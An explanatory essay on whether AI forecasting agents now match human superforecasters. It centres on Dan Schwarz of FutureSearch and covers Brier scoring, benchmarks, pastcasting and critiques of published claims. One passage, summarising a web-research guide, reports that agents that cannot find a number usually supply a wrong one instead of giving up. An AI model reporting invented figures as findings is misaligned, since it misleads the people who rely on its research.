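# Dan Schwarz on whether AI forecasting agents can match human superforecasters

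## Who is Dan Schwarz, and what would it mean for an AI to match a superforecaster?

Dan Schwarz is the co-founder and chief executive of FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting agents, which are programs that research a question about the future and answer it with a probability. In September 2024, he and his colleagues wrote that no AI forecaster yet built was likely to come close to the best humans. By mid-2026, he said in The Transcript Desk's interview *AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the superhuman level "has arrived". He added that each kind of evidence for this is weak on its own, and that even the newest language models still misread politicians' motives.

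Schwarz worked at Google from 2014 to 2022. In 2020 he built an internal prediction market there, where employees bet on future events and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. After about a year it had gathered over 175,000 predictions from more than 10,000 employees, according to *Mantic Monday*, a forecasting column on the blog Astral Codex Ten. He then became chief technology officer of Metaculus, a website where users submit probabilities without betting money, and started FutureSearch in 2023. Six of the ten people on FutureSearch's staff page, including Schwarz, had worked at Metaculus, which also runs some of the tournaments he cites as evidence.

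Schwarz has a financial interest in the question because his company, FutureSearch, sells forecasts. In the 2026 interview he invited listeners to try one with $20 of free credit. He has also signed non-disclosure agreements with a few of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, so he cannot discuss their work on forecasting. In 2024 FutureSearch had the opposite interest. Its staff disclosed then that if a thin wrapper around a language model could forecast at a superhuman level, much of their work would be obsolete. FutureSearch therefore stood to benefit both from the 2024 verdict that other people's simple bots fell short and from the current one that well-built agents have arrived. That doesn't make either verdict wrong, but both need evidence beyond his word.

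### Where superforecasters come from

The idea of a superforecaster comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 2005 he reported on about 29,000 predictions by 284 experts, who were overconfident and had trouble beating even simple statistical models. The experts had little reason to try hard, since Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners. The US intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, sponsored a competition starting in 2011. Five research programmes put probabilities on more than 200 questions, on topics from the price of Brent crude oil to changes of leadership in Russia and Zimbabwe.

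Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. As part of its method, the project selected the top 2% of its volunteers each year, called them superforecasters and put them together in elite teams, as Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe in *Forecasting Tournaments*. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that, as a group, they stayed highly accurate two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. Some of the experts the project consulted had expected them to fall back towards the average because they thought the superforecasters had been lucky.

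Individual superforecasters were less steady. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts the share who kept their status from one year to the next at roughly 70%, so some people make any single year's list partly by luck. It is also unclear how much of their success came from the set-up rather than their own ability. In the tournament's second year they worked in five teams of twelve, and Tetlock and colleagues wondered how well they would have done without the flattering title of superforecaster.

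### Scoring a forecast

IARPA ranked the competitors by Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives a bill a 70% chance of passing scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it fails. A person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

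Because the errors are squared, exaggerating worsens a forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 90% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is no better than saying 50%.

A good score depends on two separate skills, calibration and refinement. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so events given 70% should happen about 70% of the time. Refinement is the ability to tell events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose forecasters are asked about twenty events, ten of which happen. A forecaster who gives every event 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. Another gives ten events 90% and the other ten 10%, and nine of the first group happen and one of the second. This forecaster is just as well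 calibrated but scores 0.09, and the improvement comes entirely from refinement.

The Good Judgment Project used the original version of the score, which runs from 0 to 2, so its figures aren't directly comparable with those here. Its best superforecaster in the second year scored 0.14, or roughly 0.07 on the scale used here.

Even on a single scale, a Brier score means little unless it is compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information* gives the Metaculus crowd 0.127 over all the yes-or-no questions it examined, but only 0.210 on those about AI, most likely because the AI questions were harder. Schwarz likewise told Clara Collier in *Behind the scenes* that the best forecasters do not much better than chance on the future of AI, but are closer to oracles on macroeconomics. A bot that scored 0.17 would look worse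 than the crowd if compared with its overall score, and better if compared with its score on AI questions.

Schwarz ran into the problem when he wrote *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) for Asterisk. He started with about 194,000 markets on the two big betting sites, Polymarket and Kalshi, but could not compare their accuracy with Metaculus's because too few questions overlapped. The dates of forecasts also matter, because later forecasters have more news to read.

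### Which humans?

An AI could "match superforecasters" in several senses, some much harder than others. The easiest is to equal one strong individual. The blog Isegoria quotes the organiser of a prediction contest in which the median superforecaster outscored 84% of the other participants. Twelve superforecasters took part, and their combined forecast scored at the 97th percentile. An AI could therefore equal a typical superforecaster and still do clearly worse than the combined forecast of a dozen.

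"Superforecaster median" can therefore mean either the person in the middle of the ranking or the median forecast on each question, which is a pooled forecast and harder to beat. ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute that Schwarz often cites, uses the pooled forecast.

Metaculus offers two more human benchmarks. The first is its Pro Forecasters, or Pros, whom it picks from among its users and advertises for calibrated predictions with clear reasoning. A team of ten Pros was the benchmark in one of the site's bot contests, as *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* (Liptay, 2024) reports. The second is the community prediction, which Metaculus defines as the median of all users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones.

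The remaining benchmark is a market price. A share that pays $1 if an event happens and trades at 35 cents implies a probability of about 35%. How hard that price is to beat depends on who is trading. According to Kokotajlo, prediction markets in the Good Judgment Project beat teams of ordinary forecasters by about 20%, and teams of superforecasters beat the markets by 15% to 30%. Schwarz found that heavier trading on Polymarket and Kalshi was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted 90 days or more.

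Pooled forecasts do well partly because, when forecasters disagree, their mean forecast gets a better Brier score than they do on average. Suppose three people give an event 50%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.117. Their mean forecast is 70%, which scores 0.09. The gap of 0.027 is the variance of the three forecasts, and the gap equals the variance for any group. A median has no such exact guarantee, but it usually performs similarly. The person who said 90% did beat the pool here, but to beat it over a hundred questions, that person would have to differ from the group in the right direction again and again.

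Disagreement helps most when people have different information and make different mistakes. If everyone shares a bias, averaging doesn't remove it. When each person has only part of the evidence, the average tends to be too close to 0.5, so the Good Judgment Project moved its averages closer to 0 or 1. Tetlock and colleagues credit this kind of statistical pooling with a 35% improvement over a simple average.

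The evidence is mixed on whether a small elite forecasts better than a large crowd. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, by a Metaculus employee, pooled the forecasts of only the 5 to 30 users with the best records on each question. On questions with at least 100 forecasters, the full crowd did better on average. But the selected users were ordinary users with good reputation scores who weren't paid or put in teams, and their old forecasts could go stale while the crowd kept updating. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) found that elite crowds did better than lesser crowds, by a substantially larger margin than any difference between markets and polls. The contest with the twelve superforecasters is consistent with that, since the average of all 508 entrants reached only the 84th percentile. A team of Pros is probably harder to match than the community prediction, and Metaculus's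 own rankings put them in that order.

### The 2024 definition

Schwarz and his co-authors had to choose among these standards in September 2024, when they criticised four papers that claimed human-level or superhuman forecasting. They called an AI forecaster superhuman if it consistently outperforms the crowd forecast on a large enough number of randomly selected questions from a high-quality forecasting platform, and human-level if it performs as well as the crowd.

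Each condition makes the test harder to pass unfairly or by chance. Random selection stops a developer from choosing questions that suit the bot. A large number of questions reduces the role of luck, and one of the four papers had used only 31. The platform has to be good because a thinly traded market or a casual crowd is easy to beat. In a footnote, they considered requiring the AI to beat any human or combination of humans, but set this stricter rule aside as too hard to measure. They also excluded financial markets, partly because traders already rely heavily on computers.

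A reader objected that the crowd forecast was an unfairly high bar because it routinely performs at a superhuman level. The authors agreed that the bar was high, but replied that it should not be much lower, since a few especially keen and clever people still perform at roughly that level, depending on the measure. They also noted that the papers themselves had claimed to equal the crowd.

I find the reply fair as a defence of the 2024 critique, but it leaves "human-level" meaning something that very few humans can do.

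 That is a workable standard for a research claim and a confusing one for a headline.

Another reader brought up how recent the forecasts are. The community prediction favours recent forecasts, so some of its lead over individuals may come simply from being up to date. An AI that reads the news just before it answers gets the same benefit without judging any better. The definition also doesn't include a comparison with superforecasters. An AI could meet it by narrowly beating the Metaculus crowd and still lose to a team of Pros, so "superhuman" in the 2024 sense doesn't mean "better than the best humans".

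### What a forecasting agent does

A forecasting agent uses a language model such as Claude or ChatGPT to search the web, read what it finds, reason about how an event might happen, and give a probability. Schwarz thinks more than 80% of the work is good research and reasoning about the present, because an agent that has the facts wrong has no chance of making a good forecast.

The scaffold is the program around the model that directs all this. It supplies the prompts and search tools, controls when to use subagents (copies of the model with narrower tasks), and may run the same question several times and average the answers. The repeated runs act as a small crowd, but copies of one model are likely to share mistakes, and averaging cannot remove a mistake they all make. Metaculus has estimated that good scaffolds improve performance about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying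 models. FutureSearch keeps its method for turning research into a probability secret, so outsiders have to judge it by its forecasts.

Scott Alexander tried the product for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within two minutes the agent had deployed three subagents and read 16 websites. After five minutes it answered 7%, with 212 sources. It reasoned that treatments would have to work against more than 200 viruses, get through trials in time, and appeal to people who don't much mind a cold. The forecast cost $8 in credits, compared with the dollar or two that Schwarz gives as typical. A rival company's agent said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three forecasts could be wrong, and the outcome won't be known until 2040.

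That wait is the basic difficulty in testing any forecaster, and it is worse for AI. A year-long tournament shows who was best a year ago, which is still useful for people because their skill probably lasts, but by then newer models have replaced the winning AI. FutureSearch therefore relies mostly on pastcasting, which means testing a forecaster on questions that have already resolved while showing it only what was available beforehand. The company takes a snapshot of the internet saved some months earlier, picks a model whose training data ends before the outcomes, and has it forecast from the saved pages. The forecasts can be scored immediately, and Schwarz says his team had a result for Anthropic's Claude Fable within 24 hours of its release.

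The danger is leakage, where the model picks up information about the outcome from its training data or from a page edited later. In their 2024 critique, Schwarz and his colleagues listed such backward-looking tests among their red flags and said leakage was extremely hard to eliminate. A frozen snapshot is safer than a live search engine with a date filter, but it doesn't remove what the model may already have learned. Pastcasting also works badly on people, because they remember last month's news. It can compare agents overnight, but comparing them with superforecasters still requires forecasts that humans made before the answer was known.

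## How has his estimate changed, and what does he expect next?

Schwarz started FutureSearch in 2023 on the premise that AI would eventually forecast better than people. Its first forecaster, which ran on Anthropic's Claude 2, was far from doing so. Scott Alexander tried it and was not very impressed. "I don't think anybody really was back then," Schwarz told the podcast host Nathan Labenz in the 2026 interview published by The Transcript Desk.

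In April 2024 Schwarz complained that elite forecasters published accurate numbers with almost no facts, arguments or models behind them. FutureSearch had planned to produce large batches of forecasts quickly. It found that language models were bad at writing good reasons but useful for narrow research, such as looking up how earlier suits against Apple had ended, which could then be used in a simple model. He then saw AI mainly as a research assistant.

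### The September 2024 critique

Others soon claimed much more. *AI forecasting bots incoming* announced FiveThirtyNine, a bot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that supposedly did about as well as crowds of experienced forecasters. Its makers reasoned that since such crowds are mostly superhuman, the bot was superhuman in a similar sense. A Twitter thread about the work passed half a million views within two days.

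Schwarz co-wrote a reply, nikos, Mühlbacher and colleagues' *Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting* (2024), which appeared on 12 September. It examined four papers from that year and gave four warning signs drawn from FutureSearch's own experience:

- The bot lacks up-to-date information. Nobody can forecast a US presidential election well without knowing that Joe Biden has dropped out.
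- The bot finds recent information of low quality, which confuses language models even more than it confuses people.
- The bot reasons badly with numbers. Skilled people can answer some questions by feel, but many need a base rate (how often such things have happened before), a trend or, for a share price, its past volatility.
- The developers test the bot on questions that have already resolved, so the answers may leak in.

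*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, by Schoenegger and colleagues, reported that the median forecast of twelve language models was statistically no different from a human crowd's. But the models' research fell short, even though FutureSearch considered good research easier than forecasting itself. Nine of the models had no internet access, so the median would usually miss recent events. The other three could search, but worked from a single fixed prompt. When FutureSearch tried that prompt in ChatGPT with a question about whether Israel and Hamas would make peace by the end of the year, the model didn't check whether they already had.

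The statistics were a bigger problem. Schoenegger and colleagues counted two groups of forecasters as equally good if their Brier scores differed by no more than 0.081. The human crowd scored 0.19, so anyone scoring up to 0.271 would count as its equal, including a person who answered 50% to everything and got 0.25. By the same rule, someone who knew every answer in advance would count as no better than someone who gave 72% to everything that happened and 28% to everything that didn't. Superforecasters would also count as no better than all participants on the site Good Judgment Open, because their pooled forecasts scored 0.146 against 0.195, a difference of only 0.049.

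The study also had only 31 questions, too few to detect a modest difference, so finding no difference is weak evidence that there isn't one. If, for illustration, the gap between two forecasters' scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 across questions, the average gap over 31 questions has a standard error of 0.2/√31, or about 0.036. A real difference of 0.03 would then be hard to distinguish from chance. Reducing the standard error to half of that difference would take nearly 180 questions.

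FutureSearch thought much better of *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, by Halawi and colleagues, whose system did search for information. It scored 0.179, worse than the crowd's 0.149. Halawi and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the system neared the crowd's performance and sometimes surpassed it, but elsewhere they treated a difference of 0.02 as large, and this one was 0.03. FutureSearch suggested that their main claim could equally have been that a large gap remained.

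Both descriptions are partly right. The system showed real skill, improving on always forecasting 50% by 0.071, but that was about 70% of the crowd's improvement of 0.101.

The objections to the other two papers were simpler. Hsieh and colleagues compared their bot's forecasts with prices on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, using questions that resolved within two weeks. Many of these markets probably had few traders. The bot also made its forecasts after the date of the prices, and the search filter meant to hide newer information was unreliable.

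Phan and colleagues built FiveThirtyNine, a bot that used two prompts and basic search. It beat the Metaculus crowd only after Platt scaling, a statistical adjustment that moves a forecaster's probabilities closer to or further from 50%. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of AI forecasting research, gives the bot's Brier score over 177 questions as 0.0999 before the adjustment and 0.0934 after it, against 0.0952 for the crowd. FutureSearch asked whether the bot would still have won if the crowd's forecasts had been adjusted the same way. Halawi reported that the result didn't hold up on another set of questions.

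In their critique, Schwarz and his co-authors first wrote, incorrectly, that Phan and colleagues had compared their bot with the average of five random forecasts, a weaker opponent than the community prediction Phan's team had actually used. When a reader questioned this, Schwarz and his co-authors agreed that they had misread the paper and removed the claim the same day.

They were "fairly confident" that AI working alone could already forecast better than average humans, or even experienced ones. But they thought it very unlikely that any AI forecaster yet built was close to matching the crowd or the top 2% of Metaculus forecasters. They based this on the papers, anecdotes, a Metaculus tournament then under way, and their own tests, which they admitted were not rigorous enough for a paper.

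The negative part of the verdict has held up. Metaculus's Pros beat its bot team by a statistically significant margin that quarter, as Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The verdict applied only to existing systems, and Schwarz and his colleagues didn't argue that AI could never catch up. They blamed the failures on poor research and quantitative reasoning, which they thought would take a lot of engineering to fix.

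### From hybrids to "that level has arrived"

Schwarz had partly changed his estimate by 18 July 2025, the date of The Futurists podcast episode *Machine Forecasting* (2025). According to the show's summary, he thought that people working with AI had already overtaken people working without it, but that AI alone still fell short. These views are consistent because a weaker forecaster can still help a stronger one by finding facts or making different mistakes. FutureSearch made a similar shift in its own forecasts about the AI industry, from humans to teams of humans and AI, and by 2026 to "much more just AI".

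He dates the decisive change to around January or February 2026, and credits his co-founder Lawrence Phillips with noticing it. With models such as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, spending more tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) on a broad research task could produce a better answer for the first time. Earlier agents tended to trail off into nonsense when given more to do.

In June 2026, Schwarz wrote in *World modeling the US vs Anthropic standoff on Claude Fable* that the best AI forecasts were "about as good as a crowd of humans". He was predicting when Anthropic could bring back Claude Fable, which it had taken down after a US government order of 12 June. Traders thought it would more likely than not return by 1 July. Schwarz used 33 AI forecasts to estimate a median return date of 12 July, which he later moved to 7 July. He guessed that his model was probably better than the crowd.

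Fable was back by 2 July, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026), so the traders seem to have forecast this better than the AI, whose forecasts Schwarz had trusted over the market's. A single event is very little evidence about general accuracy.

Labenz interviewed Schwarz on 6 July, four days after Alexander announced on his blog that AI superforecasters were here. Schwarz said that the superhuman level had arrived, and that the systems had begun to "genuinely scare and impress us" only in the last six months. He said AI had passed individual humans and reached the level of teams of experts "faster than anybody noticed". But he was "not fully confident in this, because we don't have the right experiments yet".

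In the same conversation, he also made the weaker claim that AI was at least competitive with teams of people, and said that whether it was better depended on how one combined a lot of scattered evidence. This is easier to defend than the claim that AI is already superhuman. Even parity with a crowd would be a big change from 2024, but it would not meet the definition of "superhuman" he helped write that year, which requires an AI to beat the crowd consistently.

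Alexander's conclusion in Astral Codex Ten was closer to the weaker claim. He thought the best bots and the best humans were too close to tell apart. If forced to guess, he would put the bots very slightly ahead in finance and the humans very slightly ahead in everything else.

Others have since moved in the same direction. The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions, but de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, says they are now close. He has been working with Preseen, another AI forecasting company, so he too has an interest in the matter. By 19 November, Alexander (2026) had written in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions. He added that researchers still need to learn how far this success carries over to other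 kinds of question, such as how one event would change the chance of another.

### What he expects next

Schwarz thinks AI will become much better than human forecasters, and that people will start to see this within a year. He expects AI forecasts to become more accurate in ways humans don't understand. In his view, someone will read five paragraphs of dense reasoning that don't quite make sense to them, but the surprising conclusion will turn out to be right.

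His reason is that the world contains far more detail than a human mind can take in, so a more capable system should find patterns that people miss. For example, a human superforecaster predicting the result of a clinical trial would read the relevant papers and settle on a probability, while a model trained to predict trials might discover a completely different method that biologists and drug companies had never noticed.

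He admits that there is no way to prove any of this. His closest evidence is his impression that Fable's explanations are more compressed and slightly more "alien" than other models', but writing style is a poor guide to accuracy. He also points out that human superforecasters can't fully explain their judgments, much as a chess grandmaster may see the right move without knowing why. Hard-to-follow reasoning therefore doesn't prove superhuman skill. A superhuman forecaster's reasoning could also be easy to follow, since a model that found a new pattern in politics might be able to write it down as a program that people could read.

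When the interviewers asked for an unhedged prediction for 2029, he talked mostly about AI development in general. FutureSearch had contributed forecasts to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research, and Schwarz thinks its story is generally correct. His own forecast of something like superintelligence around 2031 is "roughly stable". For 2029, he would watch whether forecasting helps the leading labs make better decisions, for instance when they negotiate with governments.

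He is less hopeful about the public. He once predicted that big, visible prediction markets would lead to wiser government, but he now considers that prediction disproven. AI that is honest about uncertainty might do more good, but he expects artificial general intelligence to transform technology before such AI changes the culture. He wants to slow AI development to gain time.

### How much room is there above the best humans?

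Human superforecasters don't tend to agree with Schwarz about how far AI can go. By his account, they think their own work is close to optimal and that any improvement on it will be tiny. The Brier score helps to show what they disagree about. Suppose an event has probability *p* given everything anyone could know in advance, and a forecaster says *q*. The forecaster's expected score is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

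The term (*q* − *p*)² is the forecaster's own error, which would be zero for a perfect forecaster. The term *p*(1 − *p*) is the irreducible uncertainty, which is 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance. Superforecasters think they have little error of their own left to remove, while Schwarz thinks they have a lot. Scores alone aren't enough to tell who is right, because they measure only the sum of the two terms and nobody knows *p*.

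AI could still narrowly beat superforecasters even if the ceiling is low. In a survey quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on that benchmark by 2028. The median expert said 2030, and the median member of the public said 2033.

In his July post, Alexander quotes a firmer prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think AI can far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter a great deal there, but that in many real-world tasks people are already near the limit set by chance. Alexander disagrees with them in general but has found no decisive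 refutation. He expects a good indication within a year and a clear answer within two.

Their prediction is useful because it could be proved wrong, but a small, steady lead for AI would leave people arguing about the word "meaningfully". The prediction also depends on how close humans are to the limit. Schwarz gave a reason for doubt in 2024, when he spent half a day forecasting a Supreme Court case and felt that his models kept improving by the hour. The Court hadn't yet ruled, so he couldn't check whether the extra hours had made his forecast more accurate. People in tournaments can rarely spend that long on one question because they may have 30 to 50 to answer, so their scores probably understate what humans could achieve with more time. If AI pulled ahead only by spending more hours, well-equipped human teams might still match it.

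Daniel Reeves uses data to argue that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. In a 2010 study he co-authored, prediction markets' typical error was only 3% smaller than that of simple statistical models for American football games and 6% smaller for film box-office revenue. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* reports his suggestion that the simple models were already close to the best anyone could do, and that the remaining error could not be reduced.

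Alexander replies that small percentage improvements can still be useful. For the football games, adding the teams' win-loss records to a model based only on which team was at home reduced the error by 0.8 percentage points, and the market reduced it by another 0.4, half as much as the records had. For films, the simple model already included how many screens each film was showing on and how often people had searched for it.

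He also thinks sport is a special case, since leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep games close. Metaculus questions, which are mostly geopolitical, leave more room for skill. Always forecasting 50% scores only about 0.04 Brier points worse than the market on sport, but about 0.13 worse than the Pros on Metaculus.

Reeves and his co-authors had anticipated the point about evenly matched teams and looked separately at games between winning and losing teams. The markets still had only a small advantage over the model that used win-loss records. Alexander isn't convinced. He had an AI agent repeat the study with modern betting data, and it reported almost the same result, but he couldn't follow its reasoning and doesn't vouch for it.

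Reeves's study is good evidence that better methods may add little in sport. It is weaker evidence about wars and elections, where the Pros have already beaten a 50% guess by about three times as much. Even in sport, a market and a simple model could have similar errors because both lack the same information.

Alexander has tried to estimate how much room for improvement remains, using a scale based on Metaculus scores. An average human scores about 0, the best AI forecaster 30, professional superforecasters 35 and perfect foresight roughly 100. He puts the world's best team, working under ideal conditions, at 40 to 50. He then considers how high AI would score if its lead over the best humans were as large as various earlier advances. The last column of the table shows the average forecast such an AI would give for an event that does happen, when the forecast from a market of skilled humans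 is 50%.

| Size of AI's lead over the best humans | Highest score | AI's forecast |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prediction markets' lead over simple models in Reeves's study | 56 | 54% |
| Lead of Samotsvety, an elite forecasting team, over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| Estimated distance between top human chess and perfect play | 85 | 62% |

These are rough guesses. Alexander did some of the arithmetic with AI help, the Samotsvety figures rely on the team's own account of its record, and nobody knows exactly how far top human chess is from perfect play. More importantly, each estimate assumes that AI will gain as much as some earlier advance did, which is the point in dispute. Schwarz supplied data for a chart in the post and commented on a draft.

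Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond top humans. But even at his highest estimate, the forecast moves only 12 percentage points, much less than Schwarz's talk of alien intelligence might suggest. Alexander would still find that useful, because when he checks a market he often wants to know whether something is 55% or 75% likely.

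## What does he say AI forecasters still lack?

### Getting the facts right

When FutureSearch was building its first forecasters in late 2023, its main problem was getting current facts right. Schwarz recalled in the interview published by The Transcript Desk that the team kept using more tokens on web research into subjects such as the war in Ukraine, yet any expert reading the output could see that the facts were wrong. Poor information was also the first warning sign listed in the 2024 critique.

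Factual mistakes can greatly worsen an agent's Brier score, because an agent with a wrong fact is often confident. If it reads an old article and gives a 95% chance to a deal that has since collapsed, its penalty is 0.95² = 0.90, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Many forecasts also depend on several facts. An agent that gets each fact right 90% of the time will get five independent facts all right only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time.

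FutureSearch built a benchmark to measure research separately from forecasting. *Deep Research Bench* (Bosse, Evans and colleagues, 2025) describes its 89 tasks, whose answers skilled people had carefully worked out. An agent might have to find the number of medical-device recalls of a certain class, trace a claim to its original source, or judge how likely a claim was to be true. About 40% of the tasks came from FutureSearch's work for clients. The agents searched a frozen set of web pages, so later models could be given the same test.

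The best agent, which ran on OpenAI's o3, scored 0.51. FutureSearch guessed that a perfect agent would score about 0.8, because some of the answers and scoring were debatable, and that a smart generalist with plenty of time could reach that level. GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, scored 0.27. If the guess of 0.8 is right, a year of progress closed about 45% of the gap between GPT-4 Turbo and a perfect agent ((0.51 − 0.27)/(0.8 − 0.27)).

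*A Guide for LLM-Assisted Web Research* (2025), which FutureSearch published a month later, lists the agents' common failures. They trusted unreliable sources, stopped at the first thing that resembled an answer, and wrote surprisingly bad Google queries. When they couldn't find a number, they usually gave a wrong one instead of giving up. A FutureSearch employee estimated by eye that this happened in 70% to 80% of such cases. A wrong number is worse for a forecaster than a missing one, because a missing number at least leaves some doubt.

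Schwarz now thinks that getting the facts right is becoming "more of a commodity". He says a $20-a-month chatbot is close to a human expert at researching an economic or technological situation, but people who ask about their own field still catch basic errors. FutureSearch's June 2026 leaderboard is consistent with real but incomplete progress. On a revised set of 169 tasks, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 leads with 0.553, and o3 scores 0.452. The newer Opus 4.8 scores only 0.502, so newer models haven't always done better research.

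He gives no measurement to support his figure of more than 80%, which refers to the share of the work. There is some direct evidence that more research improves forecasts. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had agents split each of 500 questions into three to five smaller ones, then research and forecast those first. With this extra material, the same model's Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. The result is only suggestive, because the improvement appeared in 94% of random resamples of the questions, and the agents did the extra research two days later, so they may have seen slightly fresher news.

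### Weighing the evidence

An agent can have all the facts and still draw the wrong conclusion. Schwarz says that even frontier models struggle to understand what drives politicians. His main evidence is a paper he co-wrote in April 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a set of 1,417 pastcasting questions called BTF-2. AI agents wrote the questions in autumn 2025 about events up to the end of December, mostly in politics, regulation and economics. FutureSearch saved about 10,000 web pages for each question, and the forecasting agents could search only those pages.

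To separate research from judgment, Liptay and his co-authors ran four models in two ways. Each model first did its own research. It then answered the same questions using only summaries that FutureSearch had gathered earlier from the live web. These are the Brier scores:

| Model | Own research | Supplied research |
|---|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 0.143 | 0.141 |
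| GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 0.165 | 0.163 |

FutureSearch sums up the result in the title *Opus 4.6 does better research, Gemini 3.1 has better judgment*. The claim about research is convincing. Opus got much worse when it couldn't search, so it had probably been finding information that the summaries lacked.

The part of the claim about judgment is less well supported. When the researchers gave Gemini a longer prompt with forecasting tips, its score on the same summaries improved from 0.141 to 0.129. That gain is as large as its lead over Opus, so a score on fixed evidence depends on the instructions as well as the model. An agent doing its own research can also notice a gap in its evidence and go back to fill it, which takes judgment. Bosse and colleagues had pointed out that research and judgment can partly replace each other.

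The researchers then asked expert human forecasters to look for bad reasoning in Opus's forecasts on 130 questions. These were roughly the 5% on which Opus was least accurate and the 5% on which it did worst compared with FutureSearch's own system. The experts thought most of these forecasts were good despite the poor scores, but they found significant strategic errors in 24. The researchers counted an error only if Opus repeated it in a second run.

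Some of the errors were about forecasting technique:

- The agent showed that an extreme outcome was unlikely and then marked down a milder outcome that would also have counted.
- It trusted a base rate even though something had disrupted the process behind it.
- It reasoned well and then retreated to a more cautious number.

The others were about political and business leaders. Opus misjudged whether they would do what they had announced, or missed what they stood to gain. Liptay and colleagues call such misreadings the dominant failures, but don't give a count for each kind.

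### A strike that didn't happen

In one of their two detailed cases, the question was whether ASUU, the union of Nigerian university staff, would declare a new nationwide strike of at least seven days between 15 October and the end of 2025. The union had begun a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. Its president said the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back".

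Opus gave a new strike 72%, and 75% in a second run. FutureSearch's system gave it 30%. The union suspended its warning strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with the government in December, so no qualifying strike took place. The Brier scores were:

- Opus: (0.72 − 0)² = 0.518
- FutureSearch's system: (0.30 − 0)² = 0.090

Opus did a fair amount right. It concluded in an early note that the existing strike already met the conditions, which would have led to a forecast near 100%, but it later checked the dates and corrected itself. It also read that the union would meet again before deciding what to do next, but it left this out of its final reasoning and treated the president's threat as a plan. FutureSearch's system gave more weight to signs of compromise. The two sides had made progress on five of seven demands, the union usually gave the government some weeks after suspending a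 warning strike, and the universities would close for Christmas.

A single outcome can't prove that 30% was the better forecast. Opus's argument was also reasonable, since recent warning strikes had usually led to indefinite ones. The stronger criticism is that Opus left out a relevant fact it had already found.

In the other case, about a recycling bill in Brazil, it is harder to tell research from judgment. Opus gave the bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house because votes on it had been scheduled repeatedly and never held. The house passed it 12 days before Brazil hosted the COP30 climate summit, where the government wanted an achievement to present. None of Opus's 17 searches mentioned the summit. In a second run, Opus found the connection but still gave the bill only a 35% chance, compared with 70% from FutureSearch's system.

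Errors like these are rare but can matter. If correcting each of the 24 would have improved the score as much as in the strike case, Opus's average over all 1,417 questions would have improved by 24 × 0.428/1,417, or about 0.007. But that assumes the mistakes could be corrected without making other forecasts worse, and an agent that learned to discount every threat would sometimes miss a real strike.

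The choice of questions also makes the errors look clearer than they would have at the time. Liptay and colleagues compared Opus with their own system partly to avoid hindsight, but they needed the outcomes to tell which forecast had done better. They didn't review the other questions, where Opus may have been right for bad reasons. Because BTF-2 has no human forecasts, the paper can't establish whether superforecasters would have done better overall.

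Research from outside FutureSearch gives some support to the general finding. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), of Raven Labs and Zhejiang University, tested agents built on eight recent models. Search improved the Brier score of all eight, but the agents still made recurring mistakes in weighing and applying the evidence.

### Is the main problem overconfidence?

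Liptay and colleagues conclude that better forecasters differ mainly in their awareness of uncertainty and of the limits of their knowledge. If so, one might expect FutureSearch's system to owe most of its lead to better calibration. Their own scores make it possible to check, because a Brier score can be split into parts:

Brier score = calibration error − refinement + *b*(1 − *b*)

Here *b* is the share of all questions that resolved yes. To calculate the other two terms, the researchers sort the forecasts into ten groups by probability. The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's mean forecast and the share of its questions that resolved yes. Refinement is the average squared gap between that share and *b*. Larger groups count for more in both averages.

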